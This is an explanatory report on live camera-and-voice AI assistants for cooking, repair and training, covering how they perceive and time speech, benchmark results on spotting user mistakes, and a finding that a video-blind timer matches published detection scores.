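# Live AI Assistants That See, Hear and Speak: The Safety and Reliability of Real-Time Guidance in Repair, Training and Healthcare

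## How a live assistant sees, listens and decides when to speak

A live assistant is an AI system that takes in a continuous camera and microphone stream and gives spoken guidance while a person acts. Companies and research groups have built such assistants for cooking, machine repair, surgical training and medical examinations, and general-purpose versions run on ordinary phones. They use multimodal models, which process more than one kind of input, in this case text, sound and images or video. People usually have time to check a chatbot's written answer, but a live assistant advises them while they are already working, so they have less time to catch a mistake. The quality of its advice also depends on how accurately it perceives the objects in front of the camera.

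Suppose a person repairing a dishwasher has both hands inside it, one holding up the filter housing and the other holding a screwdriver. They ask the assistant on a phone propped against the opposite cupboard, "What comes off next?" The assistant has to complete several stages to give a useful answer, and each can go wrong in a different way.

### From camera to speech and back

According to Google's *Live API capabilities guide*, the developer documentation for the live versions of its Gemini models, an app sends video as individual still images, at most one per second. It sends sound at 16,000 measurements per second, so the model gets a much more detailed record of what a person says than of what they do. If a screw drops out of the housing and rolls under the machine in half a second, it may not appear in any image. Google warns developers that one frame per second makes the service unsuitable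 for fast-changing video such as sport.

The images and sound then enter the model's context window, the limited amount of material it can consider at once. In specifications that predate its current live models, Google limited sessions with video to about two minutes and sessions with sound alone to 15 minutes, unless the app compresses older material. The current models have a window of the same size (128,000 tokens, the small units into which a model breaks its input), according to Google DeepMind's *Live dialogue*. Removing a dishwasher pump takes longer than two minutes, so the assistant needs a record of earlier events that takes up less room than the images. Otherwise, it loses track of the screw that the person removed ten minutes ago.

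*FLUID* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a research prototype that keeps a record of the task. The software picks still images from short stretches of the live video, and a model uses them to infer what the person is doing and how far the task has progressed. A shared task memory stores these observations, everything the person and the assistant have said, and the status of each step. Another component separates remarks that need an answer, such as "which way does it turn?", from those that don't, such as "right, that's out". A further component uses the memory to decide whether to speak, when, and what to say. The same model does all of these jobs, with different instructions for each. The components run at the same time, so the system keeps watching while it talks, stops talking when the person asks something new, and drops advice that no longer applies.

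A live assistant should often stay silent. Zhao and colleagues studied recordings of human instructors who guided people remotely while watching through a first-person camera. In one collection, where people had the recipe beforehand and worked at their own pace, only 12.9% of completed steps needed a remark from the instructor. Another 17.5% drew an optional one, such as "nice", and the rest drew none. In a second collection, where people relied on the instructor for every step, 65.9% of completed steps needed a remark. An assistant that simply announced the next step whenever one was finished would therefore suit the second group but interrupt the first too often.

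When the assistant gives an instruction, such as "turn the filter a quarter to the left and lift", the person does that or something close to it. The next images show the result, and the loop starts again. Mistakes can carry over from one round to the next. If the assistant's memory lists the filter as removed when it has only come loose, all the advice that follows is based on that error.

### Turn-based and full-duplex designs

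OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes three generations of the company's voice systems. The original ChatGPT Voice used one model to turn speech into text, a second to write a reply and a third to read it aloud. This was slow, and information could get lost between the models. Advanced Voice Mode used a single model but was still turn-based, meaning that it waited for the user to finish speaking before it replied. It treated silence as the end of a turn, so a pause for thought or a background noise could make it reply too early. GPT-Live, released in July 2026, is full-duplex, meaning that it can listen and speak at the same time, and either side can interrupt. Many times a second, the model chooses whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call a tool. It hands questions that need a search or longer reasoning to a stronger model in the background while it keeps the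 conversation going.

For physical work, the difference matters most when nobody is talking. Suppose the person at the dishwasher silently reaches for a terminal that still carries current. A turn-based assistant may well receive an image of this, but it starts a reply only when an utterance ends, so the image stays in the context window until the next question. The model might recognise the danger at once if someone asked. Better vision does not help here, because the system does not run the model until the person speaks.

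Google's live interface works roughly this way by default. Software detects when the person is speaking, and the model replies to that speech. The person can interrupt at any time, which cancels the rest of the reply, so it is mainly the person who interrupts. A setting called "proactive audio" lets the model decline to answer irrelevant remarks. This differs from proactive intervention, which means speaking up without being asked, for example to stop a mistake.

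Developers can work around the limit by having the app send the model a short text every few seconds, asking whether anything in the latest images looks wrong. The assistant can then speak first, but only when one of these texts arrives.

### What the products can do in late 2026

Gemini Live, the conversational mode of Google's Gemini app, has offered free camera and screen sharing on Android and iOS since 2025 (Google, *Gemini gets more personal, proactive and powerful*). Developers can build on two newer models, Gemini 3.8 Live and a variant that reasons for longer, and both accept visual input. Google DeepMind (2026) lists video among the inputs of their predecessor, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, but in practice this means sampled still images. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live Preview* suggests that developers who stream video constantly could save money by sending frames only when there is audio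 activity. An app that did this would send no images while the person worked in silence, which is when an unprompted warning would be most useful.

As of early December 2026, ChatGPT has one voice mode that can interrupt the user and another that can watch video, but none that does both. The first, Live, is full-duplex. It has run on GPT-Live-1.1 since October 15, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). Live accepts text and single images but not video or screen sharing, according to OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT Voice*. For those, eligible subscribers have to switch to the older Advanced mode in the phone apps. The help page gives no frame rate for Advanced mode's video. OpenAI plans to retire Advanced on December 11 but keep it for live video and screen sharing until GPT-Live can handle them, according to *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of its release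 notes.

Some systems combine sight with full-duplex speech. *DIVE* (Chen, Liu and Liu, 2026) names two proprietary ones, one from Thinking Machines Lab and one from ByteDance, and several with openly released models, including MiniCPM-o 4.5, DuplexOmni and Aero Realtime. These systems receive video as a series of frames, but the input is continuous in the sense that new frames keep arriving and affecting the model's output while it speaks.

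Two of the strongest general models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, accept text and images but not audio or video, according to Tom's Guide's *Gemini 3.8 Flash has one major advantage over GPT-6 Astra*. A developer who wants to use these models' reasoning in a live assistant has to add a faster model to handle the live video and conversation, much as OpenAI does with GPT-Live. Google DeepMind's medical research system AMIE divides the work among three agents.

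### How well the models time their speech

DIVE is a benchmark, a fixed set of test cases for comparing models, and it deals specifically with full-duplex interaction. It contains 525 cases across six tasks. The largest task uses first-person videos of people who make a mistake during a procedure, and the model has a standing instruction to step in. In the other tasks the model has to

- warn of a danger that emerges gradually in conversation,
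- count repeated actions aloud,
- answer a run of questions, only some of which concern the picture,
- adjust an answer when the user breaks in with new information, and
- work out whether a remark in a group is meant for it.

Chen and colleagues set a time window for each required reply, based on the judgments of four annotators. In the mistake videos, the window opens when the error occurs and closes when the person completes the wrong action. The model can reply early, on time or late, or miss the event. The main score is the number of on-time replies divided by the number of events that required one.

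Three commercial models, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus-Realtime, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, reacted in under a second on average. GPT-Realtime-2.1 had the best on-time rate of the three, but it replied on time to only 53.8% of events, and the other two to about 41%. Open models took between 2.6 and 7.2 seconds on average, and none was on time for more than about a quarter of events. A model can have a short average delay and still miss many events, partly because the average leaves out events it never replied to. The conversations about emerging dangers were hardest. In these, a reply had to come in the gap between two of the speaker's utterances to count as on time, and no model managed this more than 24.8% of the time.

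GPT-Realtime-2.1 and the Alibaba model were on time in 100% of the mistake videos, which looks strong by comparison. The rest of the data give reason not to read much into that figure on its own.

The score doesn't measure what the model said. Another AI model judged 65% of GPT-Realtime-2.1's replies to these mistakes useful, and 51% of the Alibaba model's. Aero Realtime was on time for 53.7% of the mistakes, but only 2.6% of its replies were judged useful. An assistant that talked without a break would be on time for every mistake, and Chen and colleagues don't report a rate of false alarms, meaning warnings or interruptions when nothing is wrong.

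Zhao and colleagues scored timing in a way that penalizes constant talk. For each remark that a human instructor needed to make unprompted, they marked the first sign of trouble, the moment when the evidence was sufficient, and the last moment at which the remark was still useful. A system that makes an equivalent remark exactly when the evidence is sufficient scores 1. An early remark scores 1 − 0.7e², where e is the fraction of the way back from that moment to the first sign, so speaking at the very first sign earns 0.3. A late remark scores √cos(πd/2), where d is the fraction of the time between sufficient evidence and the last useful moment that has passed. It earns 0.84 halfway through that time and 0.40 nine-tenths of the way through. Wrong or missing remarks score zero. A separate precision score is the share of all the system's remarks that were both correct and in time.

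Gemini 3.8 Live averaged 0.06 on unprompted guidance in the self-paced recordings and 0.02 in the instructor-led ones, while the human instructors averaged 0.92 and 0.88. The comparison favors the humans because the researchers built the scoring windows around those same instructors' remarks, and a different remark at another moment might have been just as helpful. Even so, only about 15% of what Gemini said in the self-paced recordings was correct and in time, which is hard to reconcile with Google DeepMind's description of a model "knowing precisely when to talk".

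A further experiment separated timing from understanding. When the researchers made Gemini speak at each moment that called for a remark, and only then, its score for unprompted guidance rose from 0.06 to 0.26. When they also told it what had just happened in the task, the score rose to 0.35. Poor timing therefore explains much of the weakness, but Gemini still fell well short even with both kinds of help.

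Zhao and colleagues tried replacing their prototype's decision component with a model that chose for itself whether to speak. The prototype's timing score on unprompted guidance in the self-paced recordings rose from 0.05 to 0.12, but its unprompted remarks also rose from 1.3 to 14.8 a minute. More than 60% of those remarks repeated earlier ones, and it talked over the person for 75% of the time the person was speaking.

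### What a delay costs

Latency is the delay between an event or utterance and the assistant's response to it. If an assistant checks the scene every 5 seconds and needs 3 seconds to reply, a mistake that begins just after a check can run for up to 8 seconds before the person hears anything. If mistakes are equally likely at any moment, the average delay is 5.5 seconds.

The harm from an 8-second delay depends on the task. Someone who pours stock into a pan at 50 millilitres a second will have added 400 millilitres too much, which is a nuisance. Cutting a wire takes less than a second, so the warning arrives about seven seconds after the cut. A faster model hardly helps here. GPT-Realtime-2.1 averaged 0.55 seconds on DIVE's mistake videos, but that delay is measured from when the mistake becomes visible, and the cutters may have closed by then. To be useful, a warning has to come while the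 cutters are still moving towards the wrong wire, so the model has to predict the mistake.

An injection falls in between. If the needle goes in within a second and the plunger takes six more, the 8-second assistant speaks after the whole dose is in. A one-second assistant could stop the injection partway, but the drug already injected can't be taken back. A wrong drug or dose is often visible earlier, while the person is reading the label and filling the syringe, when even the slow assistant has time to speak. Whether an assistant is fast enough depends on how its worst-case delay compares with the time from the first visible sign of a mistake to the point where nobody can undo it.

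### Kinds of error

Judging an assistant's statement means comparing it with the ground truth, the actual state of affairs. Six kinds of error recur in the cases that follow:

- Misperceiving: the wire in view is blue and the assistant calls it grey.
- Losing track of the step: the assistant tells the person to refit a filter that went back in five minutes ago.
- Speaking at the wrong time: "stop" comes after the cut.
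- Reporting a fabricated finding: the assistant announces a crack in a seal that the camera never showed.
- Giving wrong knowledge: the assistant identifies the pump correctly and gives the wrong order for removing its screws.
- Giving an instruction that the user carries out wrongly: the assistant says "turn it left", and the person, reaching round from behind, turns it right.

Bad timing includes both false alarms and misses. In a miss, the assistant stays silent or gives routine guidance when the person needs a correction. For example, saying "Good, now the next screw" is a miss if the last screw went into the wrong hole.

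First-person video makes misperception likely. In their survey *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video*, Zamani and Ziaeetabar (2026) note that hands and held objects tend to cover the most informative part of the picture, and that objects leave the narrow view and come back. They also find that current models identify visible objects more reliably than they interpret actions. A brief moment of contact distinguishes picking something up from putting it down, and an assistant that receives one image a second can easily miss it. An assistant can also lose its place in a long activity, because a step may make sense only in light of what came before it.

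A misperception and a fabricated finding can sound the same to the listener, but they need different remedies. More light or a closer view may correct a misread wire, but will not necessarily stop an assistant from describing a seal that is not in the picture when it should say that it cannot see one.

A user can carry out an instruction wrongly even when everything the assistant said was true. The error shows in the images that arrive afterwards, but a turn-based assistant will not act on them until the user next speaks.

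## Cooking with a live coach: can models notice mistakes in time?

People often don't realise they have carried out an instruction wrongly, so they have no reason to ask the assistant about it. The assistant has to notice the mistake in the video and speak up while the person can still fix it. Researchers have tested this mostly on cooking, and most of the models they tried miss many mistakes or raise many false alarms. In November 2026 one researcher showed that a timer with no access to the video can beat every published mistake-detection score on one of the main tests, which makes those scores hard to interpret.

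### Why researchers test on cooking

A recipe lists steps in order, with quantities and tools, so a tester can compare what a person did with what the recipe required. Many mistakes show up only in that comparison. In *Online Mistake Detection in Instruction-Conditioned Procedural Video*, Feldman, Shimshoni and Dror (2026) give the example of someone pouring water into a bowl, which looks fine but is a mistake if the recipe calls for a different bowl, the one containing the oats. *Building Egocentric Procedural AI Assistant*, a survey of the field by Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), similarly notes that a plausible step can be an error if the person does it at the wrong time. Kitchens are also easy to film in, and a spoilt dish does little harm. Developers of military headset prototypes also demonstrated them on recipes first.

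Footage of mistakes is harder to find. In *Can Multi-Modal LLMs Provide Live Step-by-Step Task Guidance?*, Bhattacharyya, Xu and colleagues (2025) note that most large video collections show either daily routines or expert demonstrations. They chose CaptainCook4D, about 94 hours of first-person video in which people cook from recipes and get some steps wrong, many of them on purpose. Its annotations mark each action and describe each mistake. HoloAssist contains 166 hours of people handling and assembling objects, rather than cooking, while a human instructor watches and talks them through the task. It records when the instructors spoke and what they said.

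### Turning recordings into a test of live guidance

Bhattacharyya and colleagues, most of them at the chip company Qualcomm, turned CaptainCook4D into a test called Qualcomm Interactive Cooking, which they presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025. They gave each video a step-by-step plan and added what a good assistant would say: an instruction at the start of each step, a confirmation when the person completes it, and a correction just after any mistake. In one example, the person cuts tomato slices about an inch thick when the recipe calls for half an inch. The person in the recording can't hear the model and carries on regardless, so the test measures whether a model would have spoken correctly, but not whether its advice would have helped.

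Most of the models could respond only when prompted, so the researchers asked them every 5 seconds whether the person had completed the step and whether the person had made a mistake. An alarm counted as correct if it came within 15 seconds before or after the mistake. That window is generous, given that Li and colleagues argue that detecting an error 5 seconds after it happens has little practical value.

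Two quantities describe how well a model detects mistakes. Precision (P) is the share of its alarms that match a real mistake, and recall (R) is the share of real mistakes that it catches. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model catches most mistakes and most of its alarms are correct. VideoLLM-online, a streaming model, caught 98% of the mistakes when a second model interpreted its running commentary, but only 2% of its alarms were correct, so its F1 was 0.04. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 18% of alarms were correct, but it caught only 1% of the mistakes, for an F1 of 0.02. Gemini 2.5 Flash also scored 0.02.

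Bhattacharyya and colleagues then trained a small model, LiveMamba, which decides after every frame whether to speak. They had few real mistakes to train it on, so they made more by changing the instructions. A video of someone correctly adding a teaspoon of sugar becomes an example of a mistake if the instruction is changed to ask for a tablespoon. Training on these examples raised the model's F1 from 0.05 to 0.13. It also recognised 31.5% of completed steps, against 23.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

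Part of the difficulty is keeping track of the recipe. If a model misses the end of a step, it judges everything that follows against the wrong instruction. When the researchers tested each step separately, so that errors could not carry over, LiveMamba recognised 51.0% of completed steps and its F1 rose to 0.19.

Largely the same team built a second test, Ego-MC-Bench, from new recordings in which a human coach corrects the cook in real time (Bhattacharyya, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026, *Streaming Interventions*). They found the test very hard for current models, with Gemini 3 Flash reaching an F1 of 0.18. They attributed much of the difficulty to a lack of training videos that contain both mistakes and well-timed corrections. They again trained models on artificial mistakes, and the best of these models reached 0.27.

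Models also have too little speech to learn from, even in good recordings. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Assistant Dialogue Generation from Streaming Egocentric Videos*, had a language model write 30,135 conversations to accompany 479 hours of annotated video. The assistant is silent in nearly all the frames, so a model trained on every frame becomes biased towards silence. The researchers reduced this bias by training on all the frames that called for speech but only a sample of the silent ones. Even so, their system's F1 on Ego-MC-Bench was only 0.14.

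### GuideMe: more tasks and a closer look at silence

*GuideMe* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) presents a larger test built from 2,458 videos totalling 223.7 hours. Of these, 1,671 come from HoloAssist and 295 from CaptainCook4D. The rest show more cooking, from a collection called EgoPER, and fitness exercises. The researchers used a language model to turn the existing annotations into lines for a reference assistant, and kept 473 videos for testing.

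The user asks for help once, at the start. At each moment tested, the model receives the last 60 seconds of video and a text record of the conversation so far. It then either gives guidance or answers "Silent". The main test covers the moments when the reference assistant speaks and a sample of moments when it doesn't.

An alignment score from 0 to 100 measures how well a model's remarks match the reference remarks. Software pairs remarks that are close in time and meaning. The score is calculated like F1, except that matches can earn partial credit, with more credit for closer meanings. Gemini 3 Pro and ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8 were both better at giving the next step than at pointing out a mistake in the current one. Gemini scored 42.0 on instructions, 33.8 on pointing out errors and 34.3 on explaining how to correct them. Doubao scored 49.6 on instructions and 41.9 on errors.

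Liu and colleagues also sorted the responses into four outcomes. Gemini 3 Pro spoke when it should have in 41.5% of all the moments tested and stayed silent when it should have spoken in 22.0%. It correctly stayed silent in 17.5% and spoke when it should have been silent in 19.0%. These figures add up to 100% over both kinds of moment, so the 22.0% is not the miss rate. Among the moments that called for speech, Gemini missed 22.0 / (22.0 + 41.5), or about 35%. Among those that called for silence, it spoke in 19.0 / (19.0 + 17.5), or about 52%. The same calculation for other models shows how differently they behave:

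| Model tested by Liu and colleagues | Silent when it should have spoken | Spoke when it should have been silent |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 83% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35% | 52% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 67% | 18% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro missed few moments because it talked most of the time, while Qwen3.5-397B raised few false alarms because it said little. The miss rates also understate the models' failures, because any remark counts as a response to a mistake, even if the model only gives the next instruction.

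In one test video, a person asks for help making a microwave mug pizza and wants to be told about any mistakes. About three minutes in, as they are about to add salt, the reference assistant reminds them to use a clean, dry measuring spoon. GPT-5.2 says nothing, Doubao moves on to the mozzarella, and Gemini 3.1 Pro says "Perfect" and asks for baking soda. Two minutes later, the person reaches for the sauce, and the reference assistant warns them to use marinara, not salsa. Doubao praises them for picking up the pizza sauce. Gemini 3.1 Pro mentions marinara, but only as part of a routine instruction, so the person might not realise they were about to use the wrong jar. A smaller model that Liu and colleagues trained on their own data tells the person they are spilling sauce, which the reference assistant doesn't mention.

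Many cooks would not have bothered to warn about the spoon. A language model wrote the reference lines, so some of the apparent failures may be disagreements over what is worth saying. The sauce is a clearer failure, because salsa would change the dish.

### When a model relies on its own earlier statements

In the main test, the record of the conversation contained the reference assistant's lines instead of the model's own. A correct record helps a great deal because it shows how far the person has got, but a live assistant only has a record of its own remarks.

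When Liu and colleagues gave the models their own earlier remarks instead, on a subset of 100 videos, all four models tested got worse. The share of necessary remarks that the models failed to make rose from 37% to 63% for Gemini 3 Pro, from 30% to 75% for GPT-5.2, and from 11% to 88% for Doubao. Doubao's alignment score fell from 36.9 to 20.0. These three models raised fewer false alarms, but only because they spoke less overall. Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to early mistakes that build up and make the record less and less reliable.

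They consider the correct record the fairer basis for comparing models because it keeps one early error from affecting every later answer. That is reasonable for measuring how well a model judges a single moment, but the results with the model's own record are more informative for predicting how an assistant would do over a whole recipe.

The results also depend on which moments are tested. A person doing a task needs silence most of the time, so in another experiment the researchers queried the models every second. Gemini 3 Pro spoke in about half of the moments that called for silence. Giving it 120 seconds of past video instead of 60 raised its overall score in the main test slightly, from 44.8 to 47.6.

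A weakness of that overall score is that it gives full marks whenever a model correctly stays silent. Dispider, a streaming model, produced almost no output and still scored 43.6, only 1.2 points below Gemini 3 Pro.

### A timer that never looks at the video

*Speak When You See It* (Chen, 2026) found a more serious version of this problem in Qualcomm Interactive Cooking and Ego-MC-Bench. (This Chen worked on neither DIVE nor GuideMe.) Both tests query the model every 5 seconds and allow 15 seconds' leeway on either side of the correct moment. They measure F1 for mistakes and completion accuracy, which is the share of mistake-free steps that the model confirms in time. A step does not count as confirmed if the model raises a false alarm during it.

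Chen tested a timer that ignores the video, raises an alarm 25 seconds into every step and declares the step complete at 30 seconds. On Ego-MC-Bench, it reaches an F1 of 0.373 for detecting mistakes, compared with 0.27 for the best published result. The delays did not need careful tuning to the test, as the F1 was still 0.361 when Chen chose them using separate recordings from Qualcomm Interactive Cooking.

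The timer would be useless in a kitchen because it signals a mistake in every step. It also confirms no step in time, because a false alarm disqualifies a mistake-free step. The Ego-MC-Bench recordings available to Chen contain 562 steps and 397 marked mistakes. With one alarm per step, an F1 of 0.373 means that about 179 alarms (32%) come close enough to a mistake to count, catching about 45% of the mistakes.

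Other blind rules do well on the other score. One that times its confirmations and never raises an alarm confirms 56.1% of the mistake-free steps on Ego-MC-Bench, with an F1 of zero. A fair comparison therefore has to take both scores into account, and for this Chen defines the video-blind frontier. It is the best trade-off between completion accuracy and mistake F1 that a system can reach without seeing any frames. Such a system may use

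- the time since the step began,
- the number of the step and the wording of its instruction, and
- statistics from the training recordings, such as how long a step usually takes and how often people get it wrong.

Each blind rule gives a point on a graph with completion accuracy on one axis and F1 on the other. Following one rule for some steps and another for the rest gives points in between, so the frontier is the upper edge of the smallest convex shape that contains all the points. A model's margin is its F1 minus the frontier's F1 at the same or a higher completion accuracy. For example, the published model with an F1 of 0.27 confirmed 33.0% of mistake-free steps in time. A blind system can reach an F1 of 0.324 at that completion accuracy, so the model's margin is −0.054.

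None of the 18 published results that Chen compared on Ego-MC-Bench lies beyond the frontier, nor does any of the 12 models that Chen ran on Qualcomm Interactive Cooking without further training. On Ego-MC-Bench, the recent Qwen3.8-Max is the only model without further training that goes beyond it, by 0.025. Similarly, on GuideMe's measures of when to speak, a system that never speaks does as well as or better than 11 of the 13 systems in its main results.

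Chen tuned the blind rules on the test recordings, an advantage that a real system would not have. A model inside the frontier may still be using the video, but its scores are not evidence of that, because a system without access to the video could have achieved them.

### Why the clock scores so well

In Qualcomm Interactive Cooking, elapsed time barely helps predict whether the right answer at a single check is "yes, there is a mistake" or "no". If one check of each kind is picked at random, the "yes" check has the longer elapsed time with a probability of about 0.52, where chance would be 0.5.

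The timer benefits from how the tests combine the checks, because it only has to pick one moment per step, within a half-minute window, instead of being right every 5 seconds. In Qualcomm Interactive Cooking, 91% of the corrections fall exactly at the end of a step, so a rule that can estimate how long a step lasts can also estimate when a correction is due. The training recordings show how long the same steps usually take.

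These regularities hardly exist in Ego-MC-Bench, where a coach speaks in the middle of the action. Only 4% of its corrections fall at the end of a step, and only 2 of its 562 instructions appear in the training recordings. However, more than half of the benchmark's steps contain at least one mistake, so a model that raises an alarm in every step will often do so near a mistake by chance.

Chen also looked at how the models fail. Two of them spoke before there was anything to see, but they made different errors. Qwen3.8-Max failed 52.9% of the mistake-free steps because it raised false alarms. Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model, never raised an alarm after ordinary training on the cooking videos, but it declared 34.5% of the mistake-free steps complete before they were over.

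### Training on moments matched for time

Chen's remedy is evidence-contrastive training, which makes elapsed time useless as a clue. Suppose a cook finishes chopping an onion 20 seconds after starting. The training data pairs this moment with another from the same recording, 20 seconds into a step that still has more than a minute to run. The kitchen, the person and the elapsed time are the same, but only the first step is complete. A model that relies on elapsed time would give the same answer for both and get one wrong. Pairs for mistakes work the same way, matching a moment when the cook has just made one with a moment in a mistake-free step.

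Chen trained Qwen3-VL-2B in this way on 209 cooking videos, which took about 15 hours on a single graphics processor. The training used no recordings from Ego-MC-Bench, so the results on that test show how well the model copes with unfamiliar recipes:

| System on Ego-MC-Bench | Mistake-free steps confirmed in time | Mistake F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Timer (alarm at 25 s, confirmation at 30 s) | 0% | 0.373 |
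| Gemini 3 Flash | 32.7% | 0.18 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 37.9% | 0.324 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, untrained | 14.4% | 0.215 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, trained without matched pairs | 48.3% | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, trained with matched pairs | 59.0% | 0.246 |

The model trained on matched pairs lies beyond the frontier on both tests in all four training runs. The margin is wide on Ego-MC-Bench (0.17 to 0.28) but narrow on Qualcomm Interactive Cooking (0.01 to 0.06). The Qualcomm margin disappears in some runs if the blind system is also allowed to use the lengths of the cook's earlier steps.

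Tests on new pairs of moments, again matched for time, give more direct evidence that the model uses the video. The model gave the finished step a higher probability of being complete in 90–92% of pairs, compared with 65% for a rule based on how long each step usually takes. When the pairs differed in whether there was a mistake, the model chose correctly in 75–77% of them, compared with 54% for the rule. Chen also replaced the video with another recording, usually of the same recipe, and left the instructions and timing unchanged. In the run tested, completion accuracy fell from 41.2% to 13.4%. When shown only black frames, the model stayed silent.

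The model improved mostly at detecting when a step is over and when to stay silent. It caught only 18% of the mistakes on Ego-MC-Bench, and its F1 is lower than that of the version trained without matched pairs, which raised more alarms. The test also counts an alarm as correct if it comes at the right time, even if it names the wrong mistake. Chen read 25 of the correctly timed alarms and found that 9 named the actual mistake, 3 named it in part and 13 named a different one.

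### How false alarms add up

An assistant that checks the video every 5 seconds makes 12 checks a minute, so a modest error rate per check can produce frequent interruptions. If each check has a probability p of raising a false alarm and the checks are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in n checks is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In Chen's tests, the model trained without matched pairs raised a false alarm in about 18% of its checks during mistake-free steps. At 12 checks a minute, and assuming the checks are independent, it would wrongly interrupt a cook in about 91% of mistake-free minutes (1 − 0.82¹²). Training with matched pairs cut the rate per check to about 7%, but that model would still interrupt wrongly in about 58% of those minutes (1 − 0.93¹²). Reducing wrong interruptions to one minute in 20 would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.4% per check.

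These figures are too high because the checks are not independent. Each check includes all the frames since the step began, up to two minutes of video, so successive checks share most of their evidence. If an odd camera angle makes a model report a spill that isn't there, it will probably report the spill again 5 seconds later. False alarms therefore cluster in some steps, while other steps have none. Of the steps in which the untrained Qwen3-VL-2B raised a false alarm, 83% had one at the first check. If all 12 checks in a minute always gave the same result, the probability of at least one false alarm in that minute would be no higher than for a single check.

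The measured results lie between these extremes. False alarms occurred in 40.8% of mistake-free steps without matched pairs and 26.5% with them. Steps vary in length, so these are not rates per minute, but they suggest that even with matched pairs, the cook would hear a false alarm in about one in four correct steps. Clustered false alarms leave more steps undisturbed, but the assistant may repeat the same wrong warning within a step. People who hear false or repeated alerts become less likely to act on the next one.

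### Better results on familiar recipes

Online mistake detection means judging an action using only the video so far. Earlier specialised detectors often raised false alarms. According to the survey by Li and colleagues, a detector that follows the person's gaze caught 59% of the errors in the HoloAssist dataset, but only 14% of its alarms were correct.

Feldman and colleagues achieved much more in November 2026 by training a recent model, Qwen3.8-27B, on videos that include mistakes. The model receives the recipe, the current stretch of video and a list of its own earlier judgments. It starts with five seconds of video and adds five more at a time until it recognises a completed action. Then it states which step the person attempted, when the action began and ended, and whether they did it correctly. If they did not, it says what kind of mistake it was:

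- a modification, such as sweetening tea with sugar when the recipe says honey,
- a slip, which defeats the purpose of the step, such as pouring the water into the wrong bowl, or
- an addition, such as putting in raisins that the recipe doesn't mention.

The trained model reached an F1 of 84.1%, against 8.9% for the same model without training. Judging from the results for each type of mistake, it found 52 of the 68 mistakes in the test videos, with the correct type and roughly the correct start and end times. It did this while relying on its own earlier judgments, which had caused many problems in GuideMe. This is good evidence that current models can recognise mistakes in a task after training on similar ones.

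The 84.1% is not comparable with Chen's figures, however, because it averages the F1 for mistakes with the F1 for correct actions, which are far more common and easier to recognise. The F1 for slips, the mistakes that most need correcting, was 56.4%. The test was also small. Only 25 of its 58 videos contained errors, and the model had seen all five of its simple recipes in training. The model judges an action only once it is over, so it can report that water went into the wrong bowl but can't warn the cook before they pour it. It reports skipped steps only at the end of the video.

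### Live voice models on the same kind of footage

Most of the models above produce text when researchers query them, but *EgoVoice* (Kim, 2026) tested live voice models on 170 HoloAssist sessions. A remark counted as well timed if it began between 2.5 seconds before and 1.5 seconds after a remark by the human instructor. Google's Gemini Live (the version based on Gemini 2.5 Flash) and OpenAI's gpt-realtime and gpt-realtime-2 all had a timing F1 of 0.03 or less. These models are turn-based, so they wait for the user to speak, but people absorbed in a task are mostly silent.

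DIVE, whose mistake videos come partly from CaptainCook4D, seems to show the opposite. Chen and colleagues found that even Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, the weakest of the three commercial models on this task, responded in time to 89.6% of the mistakes. The newer models and the standing instruction to step in may explain part of the difference. But DIVE's on-time rate doesn't penalize constant talk, whereas Kim's F1 falls with every remark that doesn't match one of the instructor's.

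Newer live models still have trouble with timing, as Zhao and colleagues found with Gemini 3.8 Live, but training helps here as well. Kim trained MiniCPM-o 4.5, an open full-duplex model, on the instructors' behaviour in other HoloAssist sessions, and its timing F1 rose from 0.113 to 0.324. After training, about half of its remarks were well timed, but it still missed about 70% of the moments when the instructor had spoken.

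Speaking also takes time, which text-based tests don't account for. On average, the human instructors finished an instruction 1.7 seconds before the person began the action it referred to. The trained model's average was about the same, but in 28% of cases it was still talking when the person started.

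## Repair and maintenance: headset prototypes and phone-camera helpers

Repairs, like recipes, have steps that must be done in order, and a mistake in one can spoil the next. But many facts that matter in a repair are invisible. A camera can show that a cable is plugged in, but not that the copper inside has broken. A repair assistant therefore needs manuals and measurements as well as vision. Developers have built such assistants for soldiers with headsets and for people with phones. Most of the headset tests described below involved cooking or first aid, and the evidence on phone helpers comes mainly from their makers and reviewers.

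### DARPA's assistants for mechanics and medics

In 2021 DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced a programme called Perceptually-enabled Task Guidance. GCN (2021) reported that its assistants would work out what a medic or mechanic was doing and display instructions in a headset. According to DARPA's *PTG*, mechanics have to repair more types of increasingly sophisticated machines and medics have to perform more procedures. The planned assistant would learn a task from checklists, illustrated manuals and training videos. It would watch and listen through a head-mounted camera and microphone, respond with speech and graphics, and take the user's expertise into account.

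Ten teams built prototypes. *An Empirical Analysis to Determine a Common Augmented Reality or Mixed Reality Solution*, a poster from the Naval Postgraduate School, shows two of them. COACH, from the company RedShred, gives maintenance instructions, and MAGIC, from Raytheon BBN, guides someone applying a tourniquet.

McGowan, Rulff and colleagues (2025), in *Design and Implementation of the Transparent, Interpretable, and Multimodal (TIM) AR Personal Assistant*, describe a third prototype in more detail. New York University and the defence company Northrop Grumman developed it for Microsoft's HoloLens 2 headset, which records colour and depth images, sound, hand positions and gaze. The software then works in four stages:

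1. Vision models identify the objects in view, estimate their state and infer which step the person is on.
2. A three-dimensional memory stores each object's last known position, so that an arrow can point to a tool outside the camera's view.
3. A task model links each step to the state of the objects that completes it. Spreading nut butter on a tortilla, for example, is complete when the system detects a tortilla with nut butter on it. If the person moves on before then, the system can report a missing step.
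4. The headset displays the current step, labels the objects it requires and warns the person if they depart from the task.

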